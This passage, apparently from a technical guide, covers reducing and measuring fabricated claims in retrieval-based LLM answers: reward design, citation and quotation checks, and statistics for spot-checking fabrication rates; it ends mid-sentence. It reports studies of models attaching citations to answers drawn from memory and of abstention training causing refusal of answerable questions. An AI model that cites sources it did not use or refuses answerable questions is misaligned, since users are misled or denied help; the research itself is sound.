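Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, used an automated search to improve a prompt before turning to training. Their system answers customers' questions about a referral programme by searching a set of rules and customer records. With the original prompt, a judge model flagged 68.6% of the written answers from Qwen3.6-27B for unsupported claims, contradictions or breaches of the company's response rules. The improved prompt reduced this only to 58.6%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had a rate of 17.5% without the improved prompt,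 so changing the model made much more difference than changing the wording.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a different task. Models filled in a checklist and then gave a decision based on it. The researchers edited the checklist and tested whether the decision changed to match. On a fact-checking dataset, decisions matched the model's original checklist about 72% of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only about 49% of the time. Stronger instructions helped only a little. Having a separate program work out the decision from the checklist removed most of the problem, and preference training also helped considerably. The task involves no retrieval, but like grounding, it requires a model to rely on supplied text when it could reach an answer another way.

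Asking the model to reason before it answers isn't a reliable fix either. It made little difference to Setiawan's small models when a passage contained a planted error. In the summary tests, it increased Llama 3.1 70B's FaithGap from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Thakur and colleagues found that enabling extended reasoning had mixed effects on abstention when models were given retrieved documents.

### Training as an alternative

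Training can penalise unsupported claims directly. Stoianov and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3.6-27B. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate searches and answers by GPT-5.5 that had passed a filter. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers and received a reward for each. The core of the reward was

$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c),$$

where $p$ measures how well the evidence the model retrieved supports its claims, and $c$ measures how much of the information in a human operator's reply the answer covers. An answer with full support that covers half of the information scores 0.65. One that covers everything but has support for only half of its claims scores 0.5. The model therefore gains little by padding an answer with guesses.

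Operators' replies were not safe to imitate as written, because operators could see records that the model could not. Only 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in their replies were fully supported by the material available to the model. A model trained to reproduce the other claims would learn to state things it could not verify, so Stoianov and colleagues counted only the supported claims towards $c$.

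Both parts of the reward were necessary. In an earlier comparison, rewarding coverage alone led to flags on 76.7% of answers, because nothing discouraged the model from adding material. Rewarding support alone reduced this to 24.8%, but the model gave fewer written answers and addressed what the customer needed less often than it did with the combined reward.

The final version had 8.6% of its written answers flagged, compared with 13.6% after supervised fine-tuning. Expert reviewers also examined 800 live conversations for each model. They found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of answers from the supervised version and 0.6% of answers from the reinforcement-learning version. The company, T-Tech, used the supervised version only in a trial and deployed the reinforcement-learning version. The flagged rates are higher than the reviewers' figures partly because they include breaches of response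 rules and come from conversations an older bot had failed to handle.

Better retrieval would probably not have removed the remaining errors. When the researchers replaced the final model's search results with the correct passages for 207 conversations, the flagged rate barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.2%.

In the offline test, the reinforcement-learning version addressed the customer's need 71.5% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the supervised version. Its reward also penalized breaking response rules and overlong output, so the drop from 5.0% to 0.6% doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding supported claims.

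Training that mainly teaches a model to abstain can make it refuse many more answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B that its developers had fine-tuned this way. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, up from 35.7% for the original model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. T-Tech's reward avoided this problem because it gave little credit for refusing when the evidence supported a useful reply. The final model gave written answers in 88.9% of cases, compared with 60.2% for the supervised version.

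T-Tech needed 4,270 past conversations, a model whose weights it could change, and an automatic way to check claims during training. A small library is unlikely to have these.

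## Instructions to cite or quote the source

A developer who can't retrain a model can still instruct it to cite or quote its source. Nobody can observe whether a model has followed the rule "use only the leaflet", because an answer taken from the leaflet can look the same as one taken from memory. If the model must also cite or quote the leaflet after every claim, a program or a person can check those citations or quotations.

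### Four steps from marker to support

Suppose the library numbers the three rules in its leaflet and tells the model to follow each claim with a rule number and a quotation. The invented claim "Fines stop at 10 dollars" could then fail at any of four steps:

| Step | What the model attaches to the claim | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find the marker | Nothing | The claim has no citation |
| Look up the passage | Rule 7 | The leaflet has only three rules |
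| Match the quotation | Rule 3, "Fines are capped at 10 dollars" | Rule 3 does not contain these words |
| Judge the support | Rule 3, "Fines are 20 cents a day" | The quotation is real but gives no cap |

A program can look up cited passages and match quotations with certainty. It can also find every citation marker, but someone has to decide which sentences make claims that need one. A person or a language model has to judge whether the cited passage supports the claim, and either can be wrong.

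When matching quotations to the source, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept differences in capitals, dashes and spacing. They also accept an ellipsis if the fragments around it appear in the source in the same order. Suppose the leaflet read "Borrowers may renew once, but not if another reader has reserved the book." The quotation "Borrowers may renew … if another reader has reserved the book" would pass, although it reverses the rule. A stricter program could reject any quotation with an ellipsis.

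Some systems avoid the lookup and matching errors by having software copy the quotation from the source. Willison, a software developer, describes a version of this called Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a similar feature, which guarantees that each citation points to a real place in the supplied documents. Neither method guarantees that the cited text supports the claim.

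### One citation instruction in six systems

The same citation instruction can produce very different results depending on the rest of the system. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) compared six systems on 185 legal questions. All six used the same 30-billion-parameter model and searched the same collection. Five received the same eight passages for each question, while the sixth re-ranked a larger set and kept five passages. The instruction was to cite only the identifiers printed above the passages, copy them exactly, and put a marker after every claim.

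An answer passed the lenient test if a judge model rated its conclusion correct. To pass the strict test, it also needed at least one marker in the required format, and every marker had to match a retrieved passage. Qian and colleagues later rescored the answers without penalizing formatting errors, such as the wrong kind of bracket.

| System | Lenient | Strict | Strict, format errors forgiven |
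|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 57.3% | 38.4% | 56.2% |
| Structured prompt | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Improved retrieval | 60.5% | 43.2% | 60.0% |
| Researcher and writer (CrewAI) | 58.4% | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| Draft, review and rewrite (LangGraph) | 51.4% | 21.6% | 38.4% |
| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% | 71.9% |

The gap between the lenient and strict scores is the share of answers that reached the right conclusion but had missing or unusable citations. For the CrewAI system, the gap was 36.8 points, or nearly two-thirds of its correct answers. For the single prompt, the gap almost disappears when format errors are ignored. A person could probably have followed many of the misformatted citations that the program could not.

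The structured prompt required five labelled parts: a conclusion, the legal rule, an explanation, its application to the facts, and the conclusion again. It raised strict accuracy by 21.1 points over the single prompt but lenient accuracy by only 2.7. Its advantage on the strict test shrinks to 3.8 points when format errors are forgiven, so it mainly improved the format of the markers. The structured prompt also repeated the citation rules and gave a short worked example, either of which could have helped as much as the five parts.

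The two systems that made extra model calls did worst because those calls introduced new errors into the identifiers. In the CrewAI system, one call listed the relevant rules and another wrote the answer. The first call invented labels for legal doctrines, and the second cited them in correctly formatted markers. Judging by the published prompts, the second call received only the list, not the passages, so it could not have checked the labels against them. The LangGraph system added subsection numbers and extra brackets to real identifiers, and its review step approved them. Both systems used default settings, so a more careful design might avoid these errors, for instance by using a program to carry the identifiers from one call to the next.

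### What the audit in GANDR contributed

GANDR uses the structured prompt, minus six lines that tell the model to check its own work, and adds an audit in separate model calls. The audit splits most of the draft into claims and labels each one supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. But GANDR releases any draft whose five parts are present and in order, regardless of the audit's results. It released the first draft in 912 of 925 runs. In the other 13, no rewrite passed before it used up its three rounds, and it reported a failure.

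The audit therefore can't explain GANDR's 11.3-point lead over the structured prompt. Both systems nearly always return their first draft, so the most likely cause is the self-checking lines, which may have made the structured prompt's answers worse. Qian and colleagues did not test those lines separately. The lead was smaller with three other models, at 3.2 to 6.5 points.

An ablation changed only GANDR's release rule to measure its effect. When GANDR had to rewrite any draft in which fewer than 95% of claims passed the audit, strict accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%, as it rewrote most drafts repeatedly and made them worse. This is a good reason not to let the audit trigger rewrites at such a high threshold. It doesn't show that auditing improves answers, because the audit's labels almost never affect the answer in the normal system.

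The audit can still help a reader choose which claims to check. Two law-trained annotators, both collaborators on the project, labelled 148 claims without seeing the audit's labels, and agreed on 131 of them. Of those 131, 80% of the claims the audit flagged needed attention, and it flagged 88% of the claims that needed it. However, the audit's choice among the four labels matched the annotators' only 45.8% of the time.

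The 88% would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the audit had flagged three-quarters of the sampled claims. The published rates imply the annotators questioned about 11 of the 35 claims it had passed. If the audit passes most claims in practice, the errors it misses will make up a larger share of the total.

An instruction to cite every claim should exempt claims about what a document leaves out, such as "The leaflet does not say", because the model may otherwise attach an irrelevant passage to them. In one audited answer, the model stated that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause about revenue sharing. The audit marked the claim unsupported, but no single clause could have supported it.

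### Quotations that cover part of a claim

A quotation can save the reader from opening the source only if it covers the whole claim. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and was told to attach a short, exact quotation to each claim. A judge model then compared each claim with only its quotations.

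The table gives results for five of the models as shares of all their claims. For the last column, a language model searched the sections for details that the quotations had left out. A program then confirmed that the text the model returned appeared in the sections.

| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotations support at least part | Quotations support everything | Including evidence found by the search |
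|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed at steps that a program can check. It left a quarter of its claims without a citation, and 31% of its quotations did not match the source. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source, but they often left out part of the claim. In one answer, Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week starting point.

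A reader who treated every incomplete quotation as a fabrication would reject 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims. The published counts show that most of them had support elsewhere in the sections:

| Claude Opus 5's claims | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations support everything | 244 | 37.1% |
| Missing detail found in the sections | 316 | 48.0% |
| Missing detail not found | 29 | 4.4% |
| Claim stronger or broader than the quotation, or turns an association into a cause | 54 | 8.2% |
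| Quotations support nothing in the claim | 2 | 0.3% |
| No exact quotation | 13 | 2.0% |

Invented facts are most likely in the 29 claims whose missing details did not turn up in the search. The 54 overstated claims may also be fabrications, of the kind Mohammadi found when models dropped words such as "most". The search did not cover those 54, so some may have support elsewhere.

Part of the problem was the request for a "short" quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports "every point the claim makes", Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0%. The true gain is probably closer to 13 points than the measured 17, because two more runs of the original prompt gave 43.4% and 43.2%. The share rose for 13 of the 14 models, and quotations became about a quarter longer on average. In *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented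 Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) address the same trade-off between length and support by training models to quote parts of sentences that are both brief and sufficient.

Long sentences were also harder to support fully. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with an exact quotation, 59.3% of those under 25 words had full support, compared with 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. The prompt limited answers to two or three sentences, which may have led the model to pack several facts into each. An instruction to put one fact in each sentence might help, though the study didn't test this. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 5 at every length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

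These questions were easier than many real ones because the guidelines contained all the answers. Every condition in this study and in GANDR required citations, so neither can show whether requiring them reduces fabrication. In the Wikidata study, asking for evidence before the answer made citations slightly more accurate and answers slightly less accurate. The main argument for requiring quotations is that they make errors easier to find.

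### Citations attached to remembered answers

Suppose the library's model learned in training that loans last 21 days. When asked about loans, it answers from memory, then finds the same figure in rule 1 and cites it. The citation is real and supports the claim, but the model did not get the answer from the leaflet. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the model to make it.

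The loan claim is not a fabrication by the definition used so far, because the context supports it. Comparing the answer with the leaflet cannot show where the answer came from, so researchers have to change the documents and see what the model does.

Wallat and colleagues added a few words from a cited statement to a different document. They then asked Command R+ the same question again to see whether it would cite the altered document for that statement. It did so in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when the model had previously identified the document as relevant but not cited it. These rates come from a deliberate test and don't measure how often ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

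In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The model switched citations in this way for about 14% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model to give correct answers did no better.

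Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may instead be following the instruction to use the passages, since the altered passage does contain the words of the claim. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the original answer came from memory.

Experiments on a model's internal activations also suggest that answering and citing can be partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) copied activations between runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with relevant and irrelevant documents. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name, such as Uganda, appeared in both the document and the question. Amplifying the components that drive citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed answer accuracy. The questions were simple, with one-fact answers, so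 the process may differ in longer answers.

### Why the origin matters for new questions

When a model answers from memory, its citation is correct only if its memory agrees with the document. If a library cuts its loans from 21 days to 14, a model that remembers the old limit may still answer "21 days" and cite the new rule. A developer who had tested the system only on the old rules would have seen perfect citations and no sign of this problem. Good citations on familiar questions are therefore weak evidence that the model will cite correctly when an answer has changed or when it remembers the answer wrongly.

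Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory. In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, but the model answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

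Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages, so a reader can't spot them by looking for missing citations.

The rates depend on how plausible the new number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the year changed by two to five years and 16.3% when it changed by 120 or more. A model that used the original passage might still reject an absurd date, so the smaller changes give the fairer estimate.

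13.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory when it could produce the original number without documents, and 2.9% when it couldn't. The risk of answering from memory should therefore be lower for a small library's rules than for well-known facts.

Requiring a quotation catches many harmful cases. A program that only looks up the citation marker would accept "1037" with a citation to a passage edited to give a different date. If the model also had to quote the words containing the date, it would have to either invent a quotation with "1037" in it, which string matching would catch, or quote the different date, which a careful checker should notice.

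It may also matter whether the model quotes before or after it writes the answer. Anthropic suggests both methods. Finding quotations for a finished draft invites post-rationalisation. The other method is to extract relevant quotations first and base the answer only on them. The model then has the evidence in front of it when it answers, though it could still answer from memory. None of these studies compared the two methods.

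A developer can run the same kind of test on a copy of the documents. For the library, the developer would change "21 days" to "23 days" in the leaflet and ask how long loans last. If the model answers "21 days" and cites rule 1, it is relying on memory. The developer has to change every copy of the number, including any in headings. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original numbers in passage titles, where the models could still read them, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

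## How to extract, sample and count claims

A spot-check estimates a working system's fabrication rate from a sample of its actual output, because there are usually too many answers to check them all. The developer defines the population, splits the answers into claims, draws a sample, collects the evidence, labels each claim and calculates the rate.

### Fixing the population

Before sampling, the developer has to define the population, which is the full set of claims that the result will describe, such as every claim in the library system's October answers. This has to come first because a claim with no chance of selection can't affect the result. If the sample comes only from answers that users complained about, the result is the fabrication rate for those answers only.

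Uncited claims are worth including, although claims with citations are easier to check. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims in long research reports into six types. It checks claims that have their own citation and uncited claims that rest on a source cited earlier. In the paper's example, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%, and the next sentence explains the increase without citing anything. A language model finds the earlier sentence that the explanation depends on, and the checker receives that sentence's citation.

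Han and colleagues do not check claims they cannot find a source for, such as a statement that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. A spot-check for fabrication has to include these claims, because invented details often have no source. In the library answer, the 10-dollar cap and the Sunday closing have no source, and leaving them out would change the result from three fabricated claims out of four to one out of two.

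### Splitting answers into claims

The practice of scoring answers claim by claim owes much to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which checked biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. A model split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and people corrected the list. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single label for a sentence would often have been misleading.

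Each biography's score is the share of its facts that the source supports, the same ratio as faithfulness. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it answered. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its score by abstaining more often or stating fewer facts.

The way a checker splits a sentence can change the label. The library answer begins, "You can keep a book for 21 days and renew it twice." The leaflet allows 21 days and one renewal. The table shows five ways to handle this sentence, with the 10-dollar cap and the Sunday closing counted as two further fabricated claims each time:

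| Claims taken from the first sentence | Labels | Fabricated claims in the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loans last 21 days; two renewals | Supported; contradicted | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| The whole sentence, which fails if any part fails | Contradicted | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| The whole sentence, which passes because one part matches | Supported | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Loans last 21 days; renewal is possible | Supported; supported | 2 of 4 (50%) |
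| Loans last 21 days; a first renewal; a second renewal | Supported; supported; contradicted | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The third row shows a known weakness of automatic checkers. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third, so the checker passes the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern among its misclassified claims. The problem in the fourth row is harder to notice because both claims are accurate and the list leaves out the error.

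A strict rule for whole sentences avoids the error in the third row, but it gives a rate per sentence, which can't be compared with a rate per claim. This is because a sentence with several parts is more likely to fail than any one of them. *Averaging Bias* (2026) split 4,903 summary sentences into an average of 4.7 parts each.

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a claim into smaller ones. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) use the example that California and New York banned plastic bags. This contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". Trivial claims like this are nearly always supported, so they lower the fabrication rate without making the answer better. For a spot-check, it is sensible to split a claim only where the source could support one part and not another.

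Each claim also has to make sense by itself. *VERISCORE* (2024) criticises FActScore's extraction method for producing claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't identify the actor. Missing context can also change a claim's label. If the library's leaflet let borrowers renew DVDs twice, a checker who saw only "Items can be renewed twice" might mark it as supported, although the answer was about a book.

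### Differences between extractors

Developers now usually have a language model extract the claims. Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, first removes content that nobody could verify, such as opinions. It then looks for ambiguous wording and sets the sentence aside if the context does not make the meaning clear. Finally, it writes out the claims, with any added context in brackets. From the library answer, it might produce "Fines \[for late books\] stop at 10 dollars."

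Claimify was compared with three other extractors on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. Human annotators had marked which sentences contained a factual claim.

| Extractor | Claims produced | Claims that follow from the answer | Factual sentences that yielded a claim | Other sentences correctly skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% |
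| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |

DnD produced nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore. If a checker found 300 fabricated claims in each list, the fabrication rate would be 4.0% with VeriScore and 1.1% with DnD. The real gap would probably be smaller, because splitting claims more finely also splits some of the fabricated ones. Still, a developer who changes the extractor between two spot-checks can't tell whether the system has improved.

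About 11% of the claims DnD extracted did not follow from the answer. If a checker marks one of these as unsupported, the error is from the extractor, not the system under test. The checker should therefore compare every apparent fabrication with the original sentence before counting it. This comparison does not recover claims that the extractor missed. VeriScore, for example, extracted no claims from about a third of the factual sentences.

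These rankings may not hold for other texts. *TriQua* (2026) tested extractors on biographies and other long answers, with newer models as judges. VeriScore's claims were the most self-contained, but fewer of them followed from the text than with some other methods. A developer can audit an extractor on a small sample of the system's own answers. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers did this for 15 answers. Of the 410 claims, one misstated the answer and 13 did not make sense on their own. The extractor also missed three more claims.

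### Drawing the sample

The simplest method is to number every claim in the population and draw the sample with a random number generator. The developer should record the seed, the starting number that makes the draw repeatable. Checking only the first few claims of each answer would be easier but would probably underestimate the error rate. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were significantly less accurate.

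Choosing answers at random and then checking one claim from each estimates the average fabrication rate per answer, which can differ from the share of all claims that are fabricated. Suppose one answer has two claims, both supported, and another has 18 claims, nine of them fabricated. Nine of the 20 claims are fabricated, or 45%, but the average of the two answers' rates is 25% because the short answer counts as much as the long one. FActScore averages across answers in this way. Either rate can be useful, but the developer has to choose one and draw the sample to match.

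### Evidence and labels

The checker needs everything the model had in its context. If the library's system retrieved five passages, a checker who sees only the cited one may mark a claim as fabricated even though another passage supports it. The developer should save the passages when the system answers, because a later search may return different ones.

In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), annotators checked 560 claims from a system's answers to questions about a collection of 1,479 news articles. They received the nine or ten articles linked to each question, which were enough to judge 87% of the claims. The other 13% required articles from elsewhere in the collection.

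Splitting a claim makes it more important to supply the right evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised the F1 of automatic checking by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. Giving every part the evidence for the whole claim made almost no difference. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07.

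VeriTrail is an automatic checker that records where its evidence came from. It takes claims from Claimify and gives every sentence in the source an identifier. A language model returns the identifiers of the sentences that are relevant to a claim, and the program discards any identifiers that don't exist, so every recorded sentence comes from the source. The model then gives a verdict on the claim.

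Some systems write intermediate texts before the final answer, and VeriTrail works backwards through these to the source. Suppose the library's system first summarised the leaflet and then answered from the summary. If the summary already contained the two renewals, the answer would match it but the leaflet would not, and the developer would know to repair the summarising step.

VeriTrail has three verdicts. A claim is "fully supported" if the source strongly implies all of it. It is "not fully supported" if the source contradicts, omits or only weakly implies some part of it. It is "inconclusive" if ambiguous or conflicting sources would allow either verdict.

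Metropolitansky and Larson left inconclusive claims out of their main results. These were 4% of claims in one dataset and 8% in the other, and counting them all as right or all as wrong changed the scores very little. In a spot-check with a low fabrication rate, inconclusive claims can change the result much more. If 6 of 200 claims are fabricated and another 10 are inconclusive, the fabrication rate in the sample is between 3% and 8%, and the developer should report both figures. In Empirank's audit of business recommendations, counting the unresolved claims as errors would raise the error rate from 1.9% to 40%.

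The calculations below assume that every label is correct, although human and automatic checkers both make mistakes.

### How much a clean sample proves

If a checker finds $k$ fabricated claims among $n$ randomly chosen ones, the estimated rate is $k/n$. If the checker finds none, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may be higher, as with the zeros in Hintsanen's test. If the claims are independent, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is then $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

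| Claims checked, no errors found | Upper 95% bound | Chance of finding no errors if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

A system that fabricates one claim in 50 would pass a 50-claim check more than a third of the time.

The usual 95% confidence interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ with $\hat p = k/n$, is no help here because it has zero width when the checker finds no errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results. With 100 questions, its intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 6 fabricated claims out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, while the usual formula gives 0.6% to 5.4%.

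These calculations also assume that the developer chose the sample size before seeing any labels. To show that the error rate is below 5%, a developer can check 59 claims and find no errors, or check 93 and find at most one. Continuing to 93 after finding one error in the first 59 gives the system a second chance to pass, which raises the chance of wrongly passing a system whose true rate is 5% from 5% to about 7.5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with tests of trained agents, suggests extending a test only while a pass still looks feasible. This can save work, but the developer then needs a stricter bound that accounts for the repeated checks.

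### Claims from the same answer

Claims in one answer are rarely independent. If the retriever returned the wrong passage, several claims in the answer may be fabricated. A second claim from the same answer therefore adds less information than a claim from a different answer.

Let $m$ be the number of claims checked per answer and $r$ the correlation between the labels of two claims in the same answer. The design effect is

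$$D = 1 + (m-1)r,$$

and $n$ claims are worth about $n/D$ independent ones. Take 20 answers with ten claims each and a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, so the 200 claims are worth about 71. If none of them is fabricated, the upper bound is roughly $3/71$, or 4.2%, and not $3/200$, or 1.5%. The same 200 checks are worth more when the developer spreads them over more answers:

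| Answers | Claims checked in each | Equivalent number of independent claims, $r = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 50 | 4 | 125 |
| 20 | 10 | 71 |
| 5 | 40 | 23 |

The formula comes from survey sampling. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) credits it to Kish (1965) and tests it on evaluations of language models. One test used mathematics problems built from templates, where problems from the same template differ only in details such as names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

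The standard deviation grew about 3.5-fold, more than the 2.8-fold growth expected from the design effect. The main reason for the gap is that Qiu's 100 templates were a large part of a small pool, which made the first set of scores unusually steady. A spot-check that draws a few hundred claims from many thousands would not have this problem.

The correlation has to come from data. In Qiu's tests it was about 0.74 for problems from one template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from one code repository. Neither figure is about fabrication, and the 0.2 used for the library is invented. A developer can estimate $r$ from an earlier spot-check. A sample of only a few answers can't give a good estimate of its own correlation, because it shows little about how much answers differ.

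The method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) needs no separate estimate of $r$ when the sample contains many groups. It sums the products of the deviations within each group and includes them in the standard error. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one.

If 30 of the library's answers rest on the same badly worded rule, they may all contain the same error. The developer should then group the claims by rule or retrieved passage instead of by answer.

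### Checking flagged claims more heavily

Fabricated claims may be so rare that a random sample contains very few. A developer can first run a verifier on every claim, then check a larger share of the claims it flags than of the rest. This is stratified sampling, with the flagged and unflagged claims as the strata.

Suppose a verifier accepts 900 of 1,000 claims and flags 100. A person checks 50 from each group and finds one fabricated claim among the accepted ones and 20 among the flagged ones. Altogether, 21 of the 100 checked claims are fabricated, but 21% is not the fabrication rate, because half of the sample came from a group that holds a tenth of the claims. The developer has to weight each group by its share of the population:

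$$\hat p = \frac{900}{1000}\times\frac{1}{50} + \frac{100}{1000}\times\frac{20}{50} = 0.018 + 0.040 = 5.8\%.$$

Each accepted claim in the sample represents 18 claims, and each flagged one represents two. The estimated total is $18 + 40 = 58$ fabricated claims. The verifier accepted almost a third of these, so checking only the flagged claims would have missed them.

The estimate depends heavily on the single error in the accepted group. With no errors there, it would have been 4.0%, and with two, 7.6%. The standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a simple random sample of 100 claims at the same rate. Checking about 70 accepted and 30 flagged claims would reduce the standard error a little further, because most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted group, which is larger.

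*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate version to decide which claims experts should check in AI-written research reports. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult one can take an expert hours to check. *DeepFact* sampled 40 claims from each report, based on how important each claim was to the report and how likely it was to be wrong.

Their importance scale runs from 5, for a claim that the main conclusion depends on, down to 1, for irrelevant text. They give example quotas of 40%, 35%, 20%, 5% and 0% for the five levels, which for 40 claims means 16, 14, 8, 2 and none. If a level has too few claims, the others take up the remaining places. An automatic checker also labels each claim, and a claim it does not find supported gets a weight $\rho$ greater than 1, while the rest get a weight of 1. Within each level, the chance of drawing claim $j$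 is

$$\Pr(j) = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_j$ is its weight and the sum covers all claims at that level. Suppose a level has 15 supported and five doubtful claims, and $\rho$ is 3. The weights add up to 30, so on the first draw each doubtful claim has a 10% chance and each supported one has a 3.3% chance.

This design directs expert time to claims where an error would matter most. It does not by itself give an error rate for the reports. After leaving out errors that the researchers had planted, 27.0% of the remaining test claims were unsupported, but the sample deliberately contained many doubtful claims. (The experts also compared the claims with the wider scientific literature, so the figure concerns truth and not faithfulness.)

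To estimate a rate from such a sample, a developer must weight each claim by one divided by its overall chance of selection. The formula gives only the chance for a single draw, which changes as claims leave the pool, but simulating the whole procedure many times gives a good approximation of the overall chance. No weight can correct for the lowest importance level, because its claims had no chance of selection. Qiu found the same problem in a sample of programming tasks that could never include nine of the twelve repositories. A developer who wants a rate for all claims should give every group at least a small quota.

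### Comparing two prompts

Comparing two fabrication rates takes far more claims than estimating one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true rates under the two prompts. To detect the difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of independent claims needed for each prompt is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

For rates of 5% and 2%, this gives about 585 claims per prompt. The number rises quickly as the rates get closer:

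| Rates to tell apart | Independent claims per prompt |
|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 282 |
| 5% and 2% | 585 |
| 5% and 3% | 1,503 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,742 |

If the developer checks ten claims per answer and the correlation is 0.2, each prompt needs about 1,640 claims from 164 answers, instead of 585 claims. A small library is unlikely to have time for this, but it could still detect a very large effect. About 20 independent claims per prompt would be enough to detect a drop like the one Mohammadi measured in Claude Haiku 4.5, from 56% to 17% of covered parts.

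Using the same questions and passages for both prompts can reduce the number. Some questions are harder than others, and in a paired design this affects both prompts alike. The claims themselves can't be paired, because the two answers may contain different ones. The developer instead calculates the difference in fabrication rate for each question. If $a$ and $b$ are the rates on one question under the two prompts, the variance of the difference is

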